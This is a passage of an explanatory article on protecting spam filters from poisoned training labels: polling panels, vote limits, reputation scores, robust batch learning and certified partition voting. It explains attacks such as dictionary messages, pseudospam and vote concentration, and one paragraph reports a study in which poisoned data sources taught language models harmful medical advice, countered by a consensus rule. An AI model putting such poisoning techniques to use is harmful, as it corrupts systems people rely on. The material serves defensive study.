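All of these limits apply per account, which encourages attackers to get more accounts. Bursztein says such limits are a major reason for the busy black markets in accounts and internet addresses. An attacker who goes from controlling 1% of accounts to 10% can cast 10% of the votes in even a perfect poll. The patent Microsoft filed in 2003 suggests polling only paying customers, which would make extra votes more expensive.

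### How Hotmail's Feedback Loop worked

In its Feedback Loop, Hotmail polled volunteers by picking a message at random from each volunteer's incoming mail, sending them a specially marked copy, and asking whether the original was spam or good. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, by Chang, Yih and McCann, used data from early 2007, when Hotmail was polling over 200,000 volunteers a day.

The poll also included mail that the current filter would have sent to the junk folder or deleted, so the filter could learn from its mistakes. By contrast, people can use a "Report Spam" button only on mail that has already passed the filter, so their reports don't identify ham it has blocked. The poll excluded mail from the clearest known spammers, which Hotmail rejected before the system could select it.

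Polling also protects senders from mistaken spam reports by a minority of readers. Microsoft's patent gives the example of *New York Times* readers who forget that they signed up for its emails and report them as spam. A filter that learns only from complaints may start blocking the newspaper. A random poll also collects votes from the many readers who recognise the emails.

A system that polls people about their own mail needs to limit how many questions each person gets. The patent warns that a spammer could otherwise open one account, send it millions of spam messages and label them all as good. If the system polls one message in ten, a million messages would give that account 100,000 votes. The patent suggests asking no more than one question every two hours, which would allow the account at most 12 votes a day. Hotmail sent each person at most one request a day, according to Chang and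 colleagues.

Even with this limit, an attacker can concentrate votes on one campaign. Suppose the panel casts 200,000 votes a day and the attacker controls 1% of it. The attacker can fill those 2,000 inboxes with the spam message it wants the filter to accept, so that nearly all 2,000 votes are on that message. If the same message makes up 0.5% of everybody else's mail, honest members cast only about 990 votes on it. The attacker then supplies 67% of the votes on that message, despite having only 1% of all votes. If the spam has not yet gone out to other people, as in the scheme the Microsoft blogger described, the attacker supplies all the votes on it.

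Limits on each sender or campaign would help with this. Bursztein advises against letting a small group of users or internet addresses supply a large fraction of the training data. An operator could apply the same test to the votes on each campaign, and wait for votes from unrelated accounts before training the filter on them. This would delay some honest labels, particularly for newsletters that few panel members receive.

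### Checking the voters

Microsoft's patent describes several ways to find careless or dishonest panel members. The system records how often each person contradicts themselves, changes a vote or fails to reply. It can then investigate anyone whose figures look suspicious, or check everybody.

One way to check users is the same cross-validation that can find individual wrong labels. The operator leaves out one group of users and trains a trial filter on everyone else's votes. If a user in the left-out group disagrees with the filter too often, the operator can inspect that user's votes by hand, discard them, or stop polling the user. The operator then repeats the process with a different group left out.

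Leaving a tenth of the users out of the trial filter's training data works well against one dishonest person but less well against a large group. If an attacker has thousands of accounts spread across the panel, about 90% of the false votes remain in the training data. On a campaign where the attacker casts most of the votes, the trial filter may learn the false label and disagree with the honest voters. An operator can avoid this by leaving out whole groups of related accounts, if a method such as Ramachandran and colleagues' clustering can identify them.

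The operator can also test users it suspects by sending them messages whose correct label it already knows. Staff label these messages by hand, and the system adds them to the suspected users' incoming mail. If a user labels them wrongly, the operator can discount that user's labels or check them by hand until the user proves reliable.

Several test messages are better than one. Suppose honest voters label 95% of test messages correctly and lazy voters guess. With ten test messages, a rule that allows no mistakes would fail 40% of the honest voters. Allowing up to two mistakes would pass 99% of the honest voters and only about 5% of the lazy ones.

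Test messages cannot catch an attacker who votes honestly on everything except one campaign, because that attacker passes every test that uses other mail. Cross-validation finds only occasional disagreements. But to avoid detection this way, the attacker must give the operator many correct labels before and between the false ones.

### Limiting the weight of trap addresses

Trap addresses pose a different risk because the operator treats everything they receive as spam. Anyone who discovers one can send it ordinary newsletters or business mail, and the filter will train on those messages as spam. Traps also receive far more spam than a poll collects, so they can easily dominate the training data.

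The patent gives an example with ten trap addresses and ten users. The system polls the users on 10% of their mail. Half of the users' mail is spam, and each trap gets as much spam as each user. If each address gets 100 spam messages, the traps supply 1,000 spam messages, while the poll supplies 100 spam and 100 ham messages. The training data then contains 11 times as much spam as ham, and about 91% of the spam examples come from traps.

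To correct this, the patent reduces the weight of each trap message by 95% and the weight of each polled spam message by 50%:

$$1000\times 0.05+100\times 0.5=50+50=100$$

Spam and ham now have equal weight, and the traps supply half of the spam evidence. Microsoft's stated purpose was to get the balance between spam and ham right, but the reduced weight also limits what somebody could do by poisoning a trap. The patent recommends giving report buttons a different weight too, usually a lower one, because their data is biased and may be untrustworthy. (It describes a range of possible designs, so Hotmail may not have used all of them.)

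### Fixed rules as a second opinion

A small organisation may have too few users for a poll. SpamAssassin can use its hand-written rules to choose training examples without asking anyone. Each rule that matches a message adds or subtracts points. By default, the filter learns a message as ham if its total is below 0.1. It learns a message as spam if the total is above 12 and the header and body each contribute at least 3 points. It skips all other messages.

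When SpamAssassin labels messages for training, it leaves out the points from its own learned word scores. If it counted them, a word it had wrongly learned as a sign of spam could push more messages over the threshold, and training on those would strengthen the mistake. It also ignores users' personal settings, because spam that forged an address a user had approved might score low enough to enter training as ham.

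The separate minimums for header and body prevent some honest mistakes. When a friend forwards a piece of spam, the body may score many points, but the header looks normal, so the filter does not learn the message as spam. Administrators can waive this requirement for rules they consider extremely safe, which leaves only the threshold for total points.

Some made-up scores show how the default rule treats different messages:

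| Message | Header points | Body points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical spam with a forged header | 5 | 8 | Learned as spam |
| Spam that a friend forwards | 0 | 14 | Not learned |
| Typical spam with a dictionary's worth of ordinary words added | 5 | 8 | Learned as spam |
| Newspaper article from an unknown sender | 0 | 0 | Learned as ham |

The dictionary message gets through because it is correctly labelled as spam. An attacker can add the word list to a sales pitch and header that the fixed rules penalise heavily, and can test the message in advance because SpamAssassin is open source. The rules confirm that the message is spam, and the filter learns all of its words, including the ordinary ones. Requiring more approvals would not help, since an honest panel or a careful staff member would also call the message spam. Only a test of the message's content or effect, such as a length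 limit or RONI, can keep it out.

The newspaper article shows that SpamAssassin requires less evidence for ham than for spam. It needs evidence from two places before it learns a message as spam, but it learns a message as ham simply because no rule counts against it. Nelson's pseudospam, which combines harmless text with the header of a future spam campaign, could therefore enter training as ham without anyone's approval. Separation of privilege suggests requiring more evidence for ham, because a false ham label is more useful for delivering spam. Operators could close this gap by requiring some positive evidence, such as a reply from the recipient, though they would then have fewer examples of ham.

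### Giving reliable reporters more say

A poll gives each panel member the same vote. Zheleva and colleagues instead proposed giving more weight to people who have reported spam correctly in the past. (Cloudmark, an anti-spam company, already sold a system based on the same idea but had published few details.) Their design groups nearly identical messages into campaigns, and each user has a trust score $t$ between 0 and 1. When a user reports a campaign early and the system later confirms it as spam, the score rises. When a user calls a confirmed spam message "not spam", it falls:

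$$\text{reward: } t\to t+\alpha(1-t)\qquad\qquad \text{penalty: } t\to t-\beta t$$

A user can earn at most one reward per period, such as a day, but gets a penalty for every false report. The system adds up the scores of the trusted users who have reported a campaign and blocks the campaign once the total passes a threshold.

With a low $\alpha$ and a high $\beta$, users gain trust slowly and lose it quickly. Suppose $\alpha=0.1$, $\beta=0.9$, and users need a score of 0.9 before their reports count. A new user then has to earn a reward on 22 different days. One false "not spam" report cuts the score to about 0.09, and the user needs another 21 days of rewards to get back to 0.9.

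The researchers tested the idea on 30 days of real reports. They chose their first trusted users from people who had reported a large spam campaign promptly and had no record of false reports, then let the system add others. The final group had 34,803 members, less than 1% of the provider's accounts. On an average day, 43.8% of the known spam campaigns that the provider's filter had missed drew a report from at least one member.

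The trusted users also reported spam quickly, sending 92% of their reports within a day of receiving it, compared with 83.5% for other users. For about a third of the campaigns, trusted users reported at least a day earlier on average than everyone else.

The 43.8% figure assumes that one trusted user's report is enough to block a campaign. Coverage dropped significantly when the researchers required more than one, which they considered more realistic. Most people rarely report anything, so few reports are available for a rule that needs several independent ones. The scoring system also added little coverage. The initial users, whom the researchers had selected by applying fixed criteria to past reports, already covered 40.8%.

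The settings in this test made attacks much easier than those in the example above. With $\alpha=0.3$ and a trust threshold of 0.3, a new user could qualify after two rewards. The stricter rule for blocking a campaign required the reporters' total trust to reach 0.2% of the number of trusted users. With 34,803 trusted users, that is about 70 fully trusted reporters, or about 137 who have only just qualified. An attacker with millions of accounts could find that many. The real data seemed to contain nobody trying to cheat, since the system rarely penalised anyone.

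To see what attackers might do, Zheleva and colleagues simulated a service with 1,000 users, 15% of them malicious. The malicious users told the truth in 30% of their reports and sent false "not spam" reports the rest of the time. Honest users made mistakes in 20% of their reports.

| Reward $\alpha$ | Penalty $\beta$ | Malicious share of the trusted group | Share of honest users who became trusted |
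|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 14% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 8% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% | 78% |

The strictest settings excluded every malicious user but also about a fifth of the honest ones. An operator whose users seldom report spam can hardly do without that many honest users.

A patient attacker can beat even the strictest settings by reporting correctly until the accounts are trusted. In the simulation, malicious users who always reported truthfully made up somewhat less than 20% of the trusted group, roughly their share of all accounts. Reputation therefore stops attackers who lie from the start but gives little protection against those who wait. Attackers may also be able to build a record by sending spam themselves and being the first to report it. Zheleva and colleagues suggest rewarding a random selection of the early reporters to make this harder, although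 their test on real data rewarded only the first reporter.

Trusted users can help block a spam campaign, but they cannot make the filter deliver one, because the system never uses "not spam" reports as evidence of ham. A spammer who has infiltrated the group can make the system catch less spam by no longer reporting it, but the provider's ordinary filter keeps working as before.

Infiltrators can still attack newsletters and other bulk mail by reporting them as spam. If they succeed, honest subscribers who click "not spam" lose trust for disagreeing, which makes the next attack easier. Personal email is much safer because the attackers would have to report a nearly identical message.

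### Keeping one user's labels out of another's filter

If every user had a separate filter, a false label would affect only the account that supplied it, but most people label too little mail for this to work. Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009) tried purely personal filters in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* and found the performance "abysmal" for many users, so they combined a shared filter with a personal one. Each word in a message counts twice, once as itself and once joined to the recipient's name. If a user called Barney wants mail about Viagra, the filter can learn that "viagra" is a sign of spam in general but that "barney_viagra" is not.

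Pairing 40 million different words with 400,000 users gives 16 trillion possible combinations, far too many to store. The researchers used a hash function to assign each combination to one of about 4 million slots in an effectively random way. Some combinations share a slot, but this does little harm because most possible combinations never occur.

A filter with shared and personal parts was trained on ten days of Yahoo mail and tested on the next four. With the threshold set to lose 1% of legitimate mail, it let through 30% less spam than a shared filter alone. People who had labelled few or no messages also benefited, because the personal part captured the unusual preferences of those who labelled many, which left the shared part closer to what most people agreed on.

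The researchers also simulated malicious users on a public collection of 75,419 emails by randomly labeling the emails of 20% or 40% of the recipients. With enough slots, the combined filter clearly did better than the shared one. They considered random labels a harder test than consistently reversed ones, since the personal part could learn to correct for a user who always mislabels email.

A coordinated campaign might be even harder to stop. Each label makes a small correction to the shared weights and an equal one to the voter's personal weights. If one account supplies 1,000 false labels, its personal weights can absorb much of the disagreement with other users. But if 1,000 accounts supply one false label each, every account's personal weights get only one correction, while the shared weights can get 1,000 in the same direction. The combined filter therefore protects better against one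 very active liar than against a vote-gaming attack.

Chang and colleagues used a simpler form of personalisation. Everyone shares the same word weights, but each person has their own spam threshold, which depends on how much of their past mail was spam. They tested this on nearly 1.9 million messages from senders with mixed records. With 10% of ham lost, the shared filter caught 38.2% of the spam and the personalised one caught 60.8%. They studied honest disagreement over mail such as newsletters and did not test deliberately false labels. An attacker's votes would affect the thresholds of only the attacker's own accounts, but could still corrupt the shared word weights.

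Personal filters are also easier to poison by sending mail. SpamBayes was a personal filter, and the dictionary attack worked on it without any false labels. An attacker needs only about ten messages to poison 1% of a personal filter's training set of 1,000 messages, but about a million to do the same to a shared filter trained on 100 million. Giving each user a separate filter therefore makes false votes less useful but lets a small amount of poisoned mail do more damage to its recipient.

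An operator can also divide the training data into larger groups. Papernot suggests training several models on independent data pipelines, so that poison in one pipeline reaches only one model. Microsoft's patent describes a related arrangement for a filter that learns from several companies' mail, in which the provider treats each company as a label source, checks its votes against the others', and can give it more or less weight. A spammer who controls one company's spam reports then has only limited influence, but a spammer can still reach all the companies by sending each the same dictionary message.

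## How much harm can a captured label source still do?

Polls, vote limits and reputation scores reduce an attacker's share of the labels, but some attackers will still capture a few sources. The damage then depends on how the operator combines the sources' examples. If the operator pools them all without recording where each came from, an attacker who supplies 5% of them can force an error rate of about 5% in the worst case. The same attacker may do much less damage if the operator tracks the source of each example.

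### One pile of examples

Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that no learner can guarantee an error rate below $\varepsilon$ if an attacker controls a fraction $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of a single pool of training examples. For a target error rate of 10%, that is one example in eleven.

The proof constructs two different situations that produce identical training data. Suppose 90% of spam is pill adverts and 90% of ham is office mail. The rest is two newsletters, A and B, one of which is spam and the other ham. If A is the spam, 1,000 honest spam examples contain 100 copies of A, and 1,000 honest ham examples contain 100 copies of B. The attacker adds 100 copies of B labelled spam and 100 copies of A labelled ham:

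| | Labelled spam | Labelled ham |
|---|---|---|
| Pill adverts | 900 | 0 |
| Office mail | 0 | 900 |
| Newsletter A | 100 | 100 |
| Newsletter B | 100 | 100 |

If B is the spam, the attacker does the reverse, and the table is identical. More data or computing power cannot help, because the operator cannot tell the two situations apart no matter how long they collect mail. Whatever the filter does with the newsletters, it misclassifies 10% of the spam or 10% of the ham in at least one of the two situations.

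The result assumes a very strong attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the correct rule, the honest mail and the state of the learner. It also requires the learner to handle every mix of honest mail, including mixes like this one, where the disputed messages make up exactly the share the attacker needs. Random label errors are much less harmful than ones an attacker chooses. Kearns and Li cite earlier work showing that some learners can tolerate them at any rate below 50%.

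A filter that learns from only one kind of example is even more vulnerable to poisoning. For simple rules that check a list of $n$ yes-or-no features, Kearns and Li showed that such a learner can tolerate a malicious share of less than $\varepsilon/(n-1)$ of its training examples, where $\varepsilon$ is the target error rate. With 101 features and a 10% target, that is 0.1%. An operator who relied entirely on trap addresses would be training this kind of filter, because those addresses supply only spam.

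Newer theory has not changed the basic limit. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) still describes the malicious share as essentially a lower bound on the error rate. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) gives an algorithm that nearly reaches this bound, with an error rate of at most the malicious share plus a margin the operator chooses. The number of training runs grows with the inverse fourth power of that margin, so halving it takes 16 times as many runs.

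### Keeping each source's examples together

Suppose an operator wants to know how often people consider a certain kind of bulk mail spam. Each honest label is equally likely to be "spam" or "ham", so the right answer is 50%. An attacker controls 10% of the sources and always answers "ham". If the operator pools all the labels, the share of "spam" labels falls to 45%.

Now suppose each source supplies 100 labels and the operator looks at the sources one by one. Chance alone will rarely take an honest source below 35 "spam" labels, so a source with none is obviously suspect. To avoid notice, the attacker's sources must also give at least 35, which moves the average by only 1.5 percentage points. With more labels per source, honest sources resemble one another more closely, and the attacker has even less room:

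| Labels per source | Lowest plausible honest share of "spam" labels | Shift the attacker can cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5 points |
| 100 | 35% | 1.5 points |
| 10,000 | 48.5% | 0.15 points |

To avoid detection, a captured source has to behave almost like honest ones, so it can do little harm. The plausible range here is three standard deviations, or $1.5/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ labels.

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, turned this idea into a theorem. They were thinking of phone keyboards that learn from millions of people, some of whom might collude, as pranksters did in 2006 to make George W. Bush's biography the top search result for "miserable failure". Each source supplies a batch of $m$ examples, and an attacker controls a fraction $\beta$ of the sources completely. The honest sources may differ slightly from the true frequencies,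 by at most $\eta$. The error in the estimated frequencies is then, up to a constant factor,

$$\eta+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Quadrupling the number of examples per source therefore halves the attacker's effect. Adding more sources of the same size does not reduce it if the attacker still controls the same share of them. Qiao and Valiant also proved that no method can do substantially better, even with infinitely many sources.

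Their own method was impractical. It considered every subset of the vocabulary, about a trillion for 40 words, and the proof covered only attackers who controlled fewer than one source in 900.

Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, found a fast method that works with up to 40% of the sources captured:

1. Find a group of words whose frequency varies between sources more than chance would explain.
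2. Take the median frequency across sources, and score each source by how far it lies outside the normal range around the median.
3. Delete sources at random, favouring those with high scores, until the total score is low.
4. Repeat until no such group of words remains, then pool the remaining examples.

With high probability, the method keeps nearly all the honest sources. If an attacker controls 10% of the sources, the method deletes at most about 1.7% of the honest ones. Its error is larger than Qiao and Valiant's by a constant factor and a factor of $\sqrt{\log(1/\beta)}$, which is about 1.5 here. The constant in the proof is so large that the guarantee improves on simple pooling only when each source supplies thousands of examples.

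In simulations, the method did much better than its guarantee. With 1,000 examples per source and 40% of the sources captured, it was nearly as accurate as an ideal method that knew which sources to ignore. The most damaging attackers submitted examples that were moderately different from honest ones, because attackers with very different examples were easy to catch and those with very similar examples had little effect.

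### From word counts to filters

Estimating frequencies is a simpler task than filtering spam. Jain and Orlitsky (2020), in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, extended the result to any classifier that chooses between two labels. Pooling the examples can add errors in proportion to $\beta$. After their method removes suspicious sources, the extra error over the best available classifier is at most a constant times

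$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\beta)}{m}}$$

For most kinds of classifier, the proof does not provide a fast way to choose the sources. The 2020 paper gives one only for classifiers that use a single number, such as an overall spam score, not for filters that weigh thousands of words.

None of the studies of source-level defences described here tested a spam filter, and email fits the theory poorly. People disagree about newsletters, so $\eta$ may be large, and larger batches do not reduce it. Individual users also supply few labels. Someone who answers Hotmail's poll every day gives about 30 a month, and $\sqrt{30}$ is about 5.5. Limiting each account to a few votes weakens an attacker who votes constantly, but it gives the operator less evidence about each account. Companies and other large sources are easier to compare because they can supply thousands of labels.

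Third, the guarantee limits the total number of errors but not which messages they affect. If one supplier's bids make up 0.1% of a company's mail, a filter could mark every bid as spam and still be 99.9% accurate. An attacker with 1% of a polling panel may also supply most of the votes on a single campaign, so $\beta$ for that campaign can be far above 1%.

Some defences against captured sources work less well when a filter has many features. In *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026) studied sources that each have their own correct model, as email users do. They found that, with $d$ features and $m$ examples per source, several popular defences leave an error of about $\beta\sqrt{d/m}$ in the worst case, while the theoretical minimum is about $\beta/\sqrt{m}$. With 10,000 features, that error is about 100 times the minimum.

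One of those defences gives each source an outlier score and drops the sources with the highest scores. An attacker can still change the few features that matter, as with a distance test on single messages. Tian and colleagues nearly reached the minimum by looking for directions in which the sources vary too much as a group, an approach similar to Jain and Orlitsky's.

Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026) returned to word frequencies in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*. Their method is fast and matches Jain and Orlitsky's rate, and small differences between honest sources add only a proportional error. They also proved that a broad class of fast algorithms cannot do substantially better. Their work links protection against poisoning to privacy, since both require that no one person's data can change the result much.

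All these methods fail if an attacker controls half of the sources, because the operator then cannot tell which half is honest. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) considers data in which most sources may be unreliable, but its algorithm produces a list of candidate models rather than one, so the operator needs some other way to choose among them. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) points out that a very small trusted set can make accurate estimates possible even when the rest of the data is mostly corrupt.

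### Separate filters and a vote

An operator can also train a separate filter on each source and let the filters vote on every message. Papernot suggested this without testing it, and Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, worked out what such a vote can guarantee.

Suppose 15 filters vote on an email, with 11 calling it ham and 4 calling it spam. In the worst case, every filter the attacker captures switches from the majority to the minority:

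| Filters captured | Ham votes | Spam votes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 4 | Ham |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | Ham |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | Spam |

In general, if the winning label has $a$ votes and the other has $b$, and ties cannot occur, the verdict survives the capture of any

$$\Big\lfloor\frac{a-b}{2}\Big\rfloor$$

filters. It doesn't matter what the attacker puts into the training data or how badly the captured filters behave. An attacker who captures four of the 15 at random has only a 24% chance of reversing this verdict, because all four must come from the majority. On the other hand, a vote of 8 to 7 gives no protection, since one capture reverses it.

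Levine and Feizi assigned each example to a group by hashing its contents, not by its source. Adding one example can then affect only one filter, so their guarantee is based on the number of poisoned examples. That is weak protection against someone who can send many messages. If an attacker sends 101 slightly different dictionary messages, some will almost certainly reach each of the 15 groups, and the poisoned share of each group will be about the same as in the undivided data.

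If all of a label source's examples go to the same filter, the guarantee depends on how many sources an attacker captures rather than how many examples are bad. A captured source can supply a million bad examples and still affect only one filter. This meets the general condition in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) that corrupting one object must affect only one group. The guarantee does not cover a dictionary message mailed to every source.

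### What the vote costs

Each filter in the vote learns from only part of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on three image collections. The last column shows how many training images could be added or removed with the vote still guaranteed to be correct for half of the test images.

| Images | Number of classifiers | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned images tolerated |
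|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None |
| Road signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Road signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

The vote is always more accurate than a single classifier, but dividing the data into too many groups makes both less accurate. It can even reduce the protection, because weak classifiers disagree more, which leaves the winning label with a smaller margin. With 1,000 groups, each classifier for the photographs had only about 50 training images.

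The loss of accuracy was much smaller when the attacker could change only labels. In this version, all the classifiers learned general features from the whole collection without labels, then each used the labels from its own group. Accuracy on the photographs fell only from 91% with 50 groups to 89% with 1,000, and with 1,000 groups the defense tolerated 392 false labels. This version suits an attack by false votes, but it assumes that the messages themselves are trustworthy, which is untrue of dictionary messages and pseudospam.

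*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) suggests that operators may not need so many groups. The original guarantee assumes that one bad example is enough to capture a classifier. The newer method calculates how many false labels each classifier can withstand, and the paper's results show that a few robust classifiers can give stronger guarantees than many groups.

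Dividing the training data might reduce accuracy less for email than for photographs, since SpamBayes reportedly works well with very few training messages. But sources also differ in language and subject, so a filter trained on one company's mail may misjudge another's. Those errors would narrow the margin before any attack.

### How many sources must agree?

A majority vote gives equal weight to blocking legitimate mail and delivering spam, but an operator can set a different threshold. If the filter delivers a message only when all 15 sources label it ham, one honest source can stop a piece of spam, but one captured source can also block any legitimate message. If the filter blocks a message only when all 15 sources label it spam, one captured source can get spam delivered.

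In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off with language models. They trained one model on each source, used the models' consensus to generate new training answers word by word, and trained a final model on those answers. An attacker could corrupt everything a source supplied. In one experiment, up to three of the four sources taught harmful medical advice along with a useful skill. Under a rule that accepted only changes shared by every model, the final model kept the skill and gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5% of its medical answers.

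The researchers also tried requiring support from only three of the four models. With one bad source, 1 of 80 answers was bad, rising to 13 with two bad sources and 36 with three. But requiring all four to agree can also remove harmless behavior. When only three of the four sources taught a habit of ending answers with a joke, the unanimous rule removed it from all 128 test answers, while the three-source rule kept it in 104.

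Real sources would be harder for the method to handle than the ones in these tests. The bad sources in the medical experiment did not adapt to the agreement rule, and the good and bad sources shared the same examples of the useful skill. Narang and colleagues also warn that one actor posing as several sources can fake the agreement the method depends on.

### When one attack captures several sources

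If an attacker has a chance $p$ of capturing each of two approvals, and the captures have a correlation $\rho$, the chance of capturing both is

$$P(\text{both})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two label sources each have a probability $p=0.1$ of being captured, the chance that both are captured is 1% only if the captures are independent. A correlation of 0.1 between the captures raises it to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%.

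A larger vote has the same weakness. To reverse the verdict on the email that 11 of 15 filters classify as ham, an attacker must capture at least four of those 11. If the attacker has an independent 10% chance of capturing each filter, the chance of success is about 1.9%. But if five of the 11 get their labels from the same company, capturing the company captures all five. If the chance of capturing the company is also 10%, the chance of reversing the verdict rises to about 10.1%.

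Sources can share a weakness even when they look separate:

- **One botnet behind many accounts.** A single spammer may control thousands of stolen accounts that belong to different people. Treating each as an independent source would greatly overstate the protection.
- **Shared suppliers.** Two companies may use the same contractor, anti-spam product or list of bad senders. An attacker who corrupts that supplier then corrupts both companies' labels.
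- **One source trained on another's verdicts.** Kaspersky's DeepQuarantine learned from labels assigned by the company's main spam filter, so a message that fools the main filter also enters DeepQuarantine's training data with the wrong label. People can copy a filter too, as when a SpamBayes user leaves its suggested labels unchanged.

An operator can look for shared weaknesses by comparing the sources' mistakes on a trusted set. If two sources each mislabel 5% of 10,000 messages independently, they should both be wrong on about 25. If they are both wrong on 300, their mistakes are related. The reason may be harmless, since borderline messages are hard for every source to label, so the comparison works best on messages with obvious labels. It also cannot reveal a common owner who has behaved honestly so far. To find one, the operator needs to know who runs each source, where its labels come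 from and which systems it shares with the others.

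## What does early rejection cost honest users?

Suppose a mail service receives 1,000,000 reports in a week and 1,000 of them are malicious. These figures are hypothetical. The service tests every report before training on it, and the test catches 95% of malicious reports and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious reports | 50 | 950 |
| Honest reports | 989,010 | 9,990 |

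The test cuts the share of malicious reports from 0.1% to 0.005%, but 91% of the reports it rejects are honest. For at least half of the rejected reports to be malicious, it would have to reject no more than about 0.1% of honest reports. If attackers sent 100,000 of a week's million reports, the same test would reject 95,000 malicious reports and 9,000 honest ones. The operator usually doesn't know how many of a week's reports are malicious.

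The tests reject unusual examples, so the losses fall mostly on honest users whose mail is unusual. Losing a random 1% of honest reports would hardly affect a filter with a million examples, but concentrated losses can remove most of the examples of one kind of mail. Suppose 50 of a service's 10,000 ham examples are in Portuguese, and a distance test rejects 100 examples, 40 of them Portuguese. The filter loses 80% of its Portuguese ham examples, even though the test rejects only 1% of examples overall. A new spam campaign or a new company's delivery notices can look just as unusual, and the filter then keeps misjudging them until the operator updates the test.

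In *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2021) measured these losses on the TREC 2005 spam collection. They trained filters on about 17,500 messages and attacked them by adding between 1,000 and 6,000 real messages with the wrong label.

| Cleaning method | Clean mail flagged, no attack | Clean mail flagged, worst attack | Accuracy of a support vector machine, no attack |
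|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95.2% |
| Their mixture model | 1.8% | 11% | 96.8% |
| An older mixture model that assumes one class is clean | 5% | 39% | 95.8% |
| Vote of the ten nearest neighbours | 7.5% | 21% | 90.0% |

The neighbour vote, a relabelling method that Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu proposed in 2018, lowered the filter's accuracy by five percentage points when there was no attack. Even with 1,000 mislabelled messages in the training set, two of the three kinds of filter did worse with the neighbour vote than with no defence. Li and colleagues took the number of neighbours from the earlier work, so an operator who tuned that number for email might do better.

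Their own method's mistakes did much less harm. The clean messages it flagged lay close to the line between spam and ham, and removing them slightly raised overall accuracy. (The 789 such messages reported in the text would be 4.5% of the training set, not 1.8%.) However, a filter trained without them classified only 59% of them correctly. Rejection is only partly to blame, since these messages were already hard to classify, but anyone who receives a lot of similar mail gets a filter that does little better than chance on it.

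### How a filter can preserve its own mistakes

Some tests reject a label because the filter strongly disagrees with it. When the filter is wrong, that rule rejects the correct labels.

Suppose spammers have forged a supplier's domain name, so that it appears in 20 of 5,000 spam messages and in no ham. SpamBayes gives the name a score of 0.98. The supplier's real mail then starts to arrive, and the user moves 20 messages out of the spam folder. If the filter learns them as ham, the score falls to 0.50 and SpamBayes ignores the name. If the operator rejects every label that contradicts a confident classification by the filter, the score stays at 0.98, however many messages the user moves. If the filter also trains on its own classifications, it learns each new message from the supplier as spam, which raises the score further.

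*Online Active Learning Methods for Fast Label-Efficient Spam Filtering* (Sculley, 2007) describes a similar problem with filters that request a label only when they are uncertain about a message. These filters needed as little as 10% of the labels that random requests needed for the same performance. But a filter that starts out confidently wrong would never request a label, so it would never improve. This did not happen in the tests, because the filters tended to make low-confidence mistakes before high-confidence ones. An operator can't count on that after a dictionary attack, which can make a filter confidently wrong in a single retraining.

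Another of the methods Sculley tested avoids the trap by always leaving some chance of a request:

$$P(\text{request})=\frac{b}{b+|p|}$$

Here $|p|$ is the message's distance from the filter's dividing line, and $b$ sets how often the filter requests a label. With $b=0.1$, the filter always requests a label for a message on the line, and does so for about one in ten messages at a distance of 0.9. An operator could similarly get a second opinion on a random tenth of the disputed labels that the filter rates most likely to be wrong.

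Corrections are valuable partly because filters get few of them. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) considers users who never check the mail that a filter marks as spam. The filter then gets no corrections when it marks legitimate mail as spam, which can cripple simple filters that learn only from their mistakes. Virus Bulletin's *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008) reports that, of more than 1,000 visitors to the magazine's website, 52% said they checked their spam folder regularly and 12% said they never did. People who visit a website about computer security probably check more often than most.

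### Honest people make more mistakes than good filters

Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, measured how often people mislabel mail. They used votes from SpamOrHam, a website where members of the public sorted messages from the TREC 2005 collection. For each of 80,476 messages with at least two votes, they picked one vote at random as the training label and another as an independent check. They also had the collection creators' own careful labels.

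The two votes disagreed on 10% of the messages, and each set of votes differed from the careful labels on 6.9%. If each voter errs independently at a rate $e$, two voters disagree at a rate of $2e(1-e)$, so 10% disagreement implies that each is wrong about 5% of the time. Cormack and Kołcz estimated 5.2%. They expected labels from a report button to be even less accurate if the operator assumes every unreported message is ham.

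They then trained 17 filters on the error-filled votes. The best filter's error rate was about 0.85%, roughly a sixth of the error rate in its training labels. Where its classifications differed from the collection's careful labels, the independent votes matched the filter's significantly more often.

The 0.85% is less certain than the ranking, because Cormack and Kołcz measured it against labels they had made by combining the filters' own verdicts. Filters that make the same errors would all look better than they are. The volunteers were also judging strangers' mail, but a second collection of 198,574 messages, labelled by their recipients, seemed to contain about as many errors.

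These results make disagreement with the filter poor evidence of an attack. Take the million reports again, and suppose that honest labels are wrong 5.2% of the time, the filter is wrong 0.85% of the time, these errors are independent, and the filter disputes every malicious label:

| Reason for the disagreement | Reports |
|---|---|
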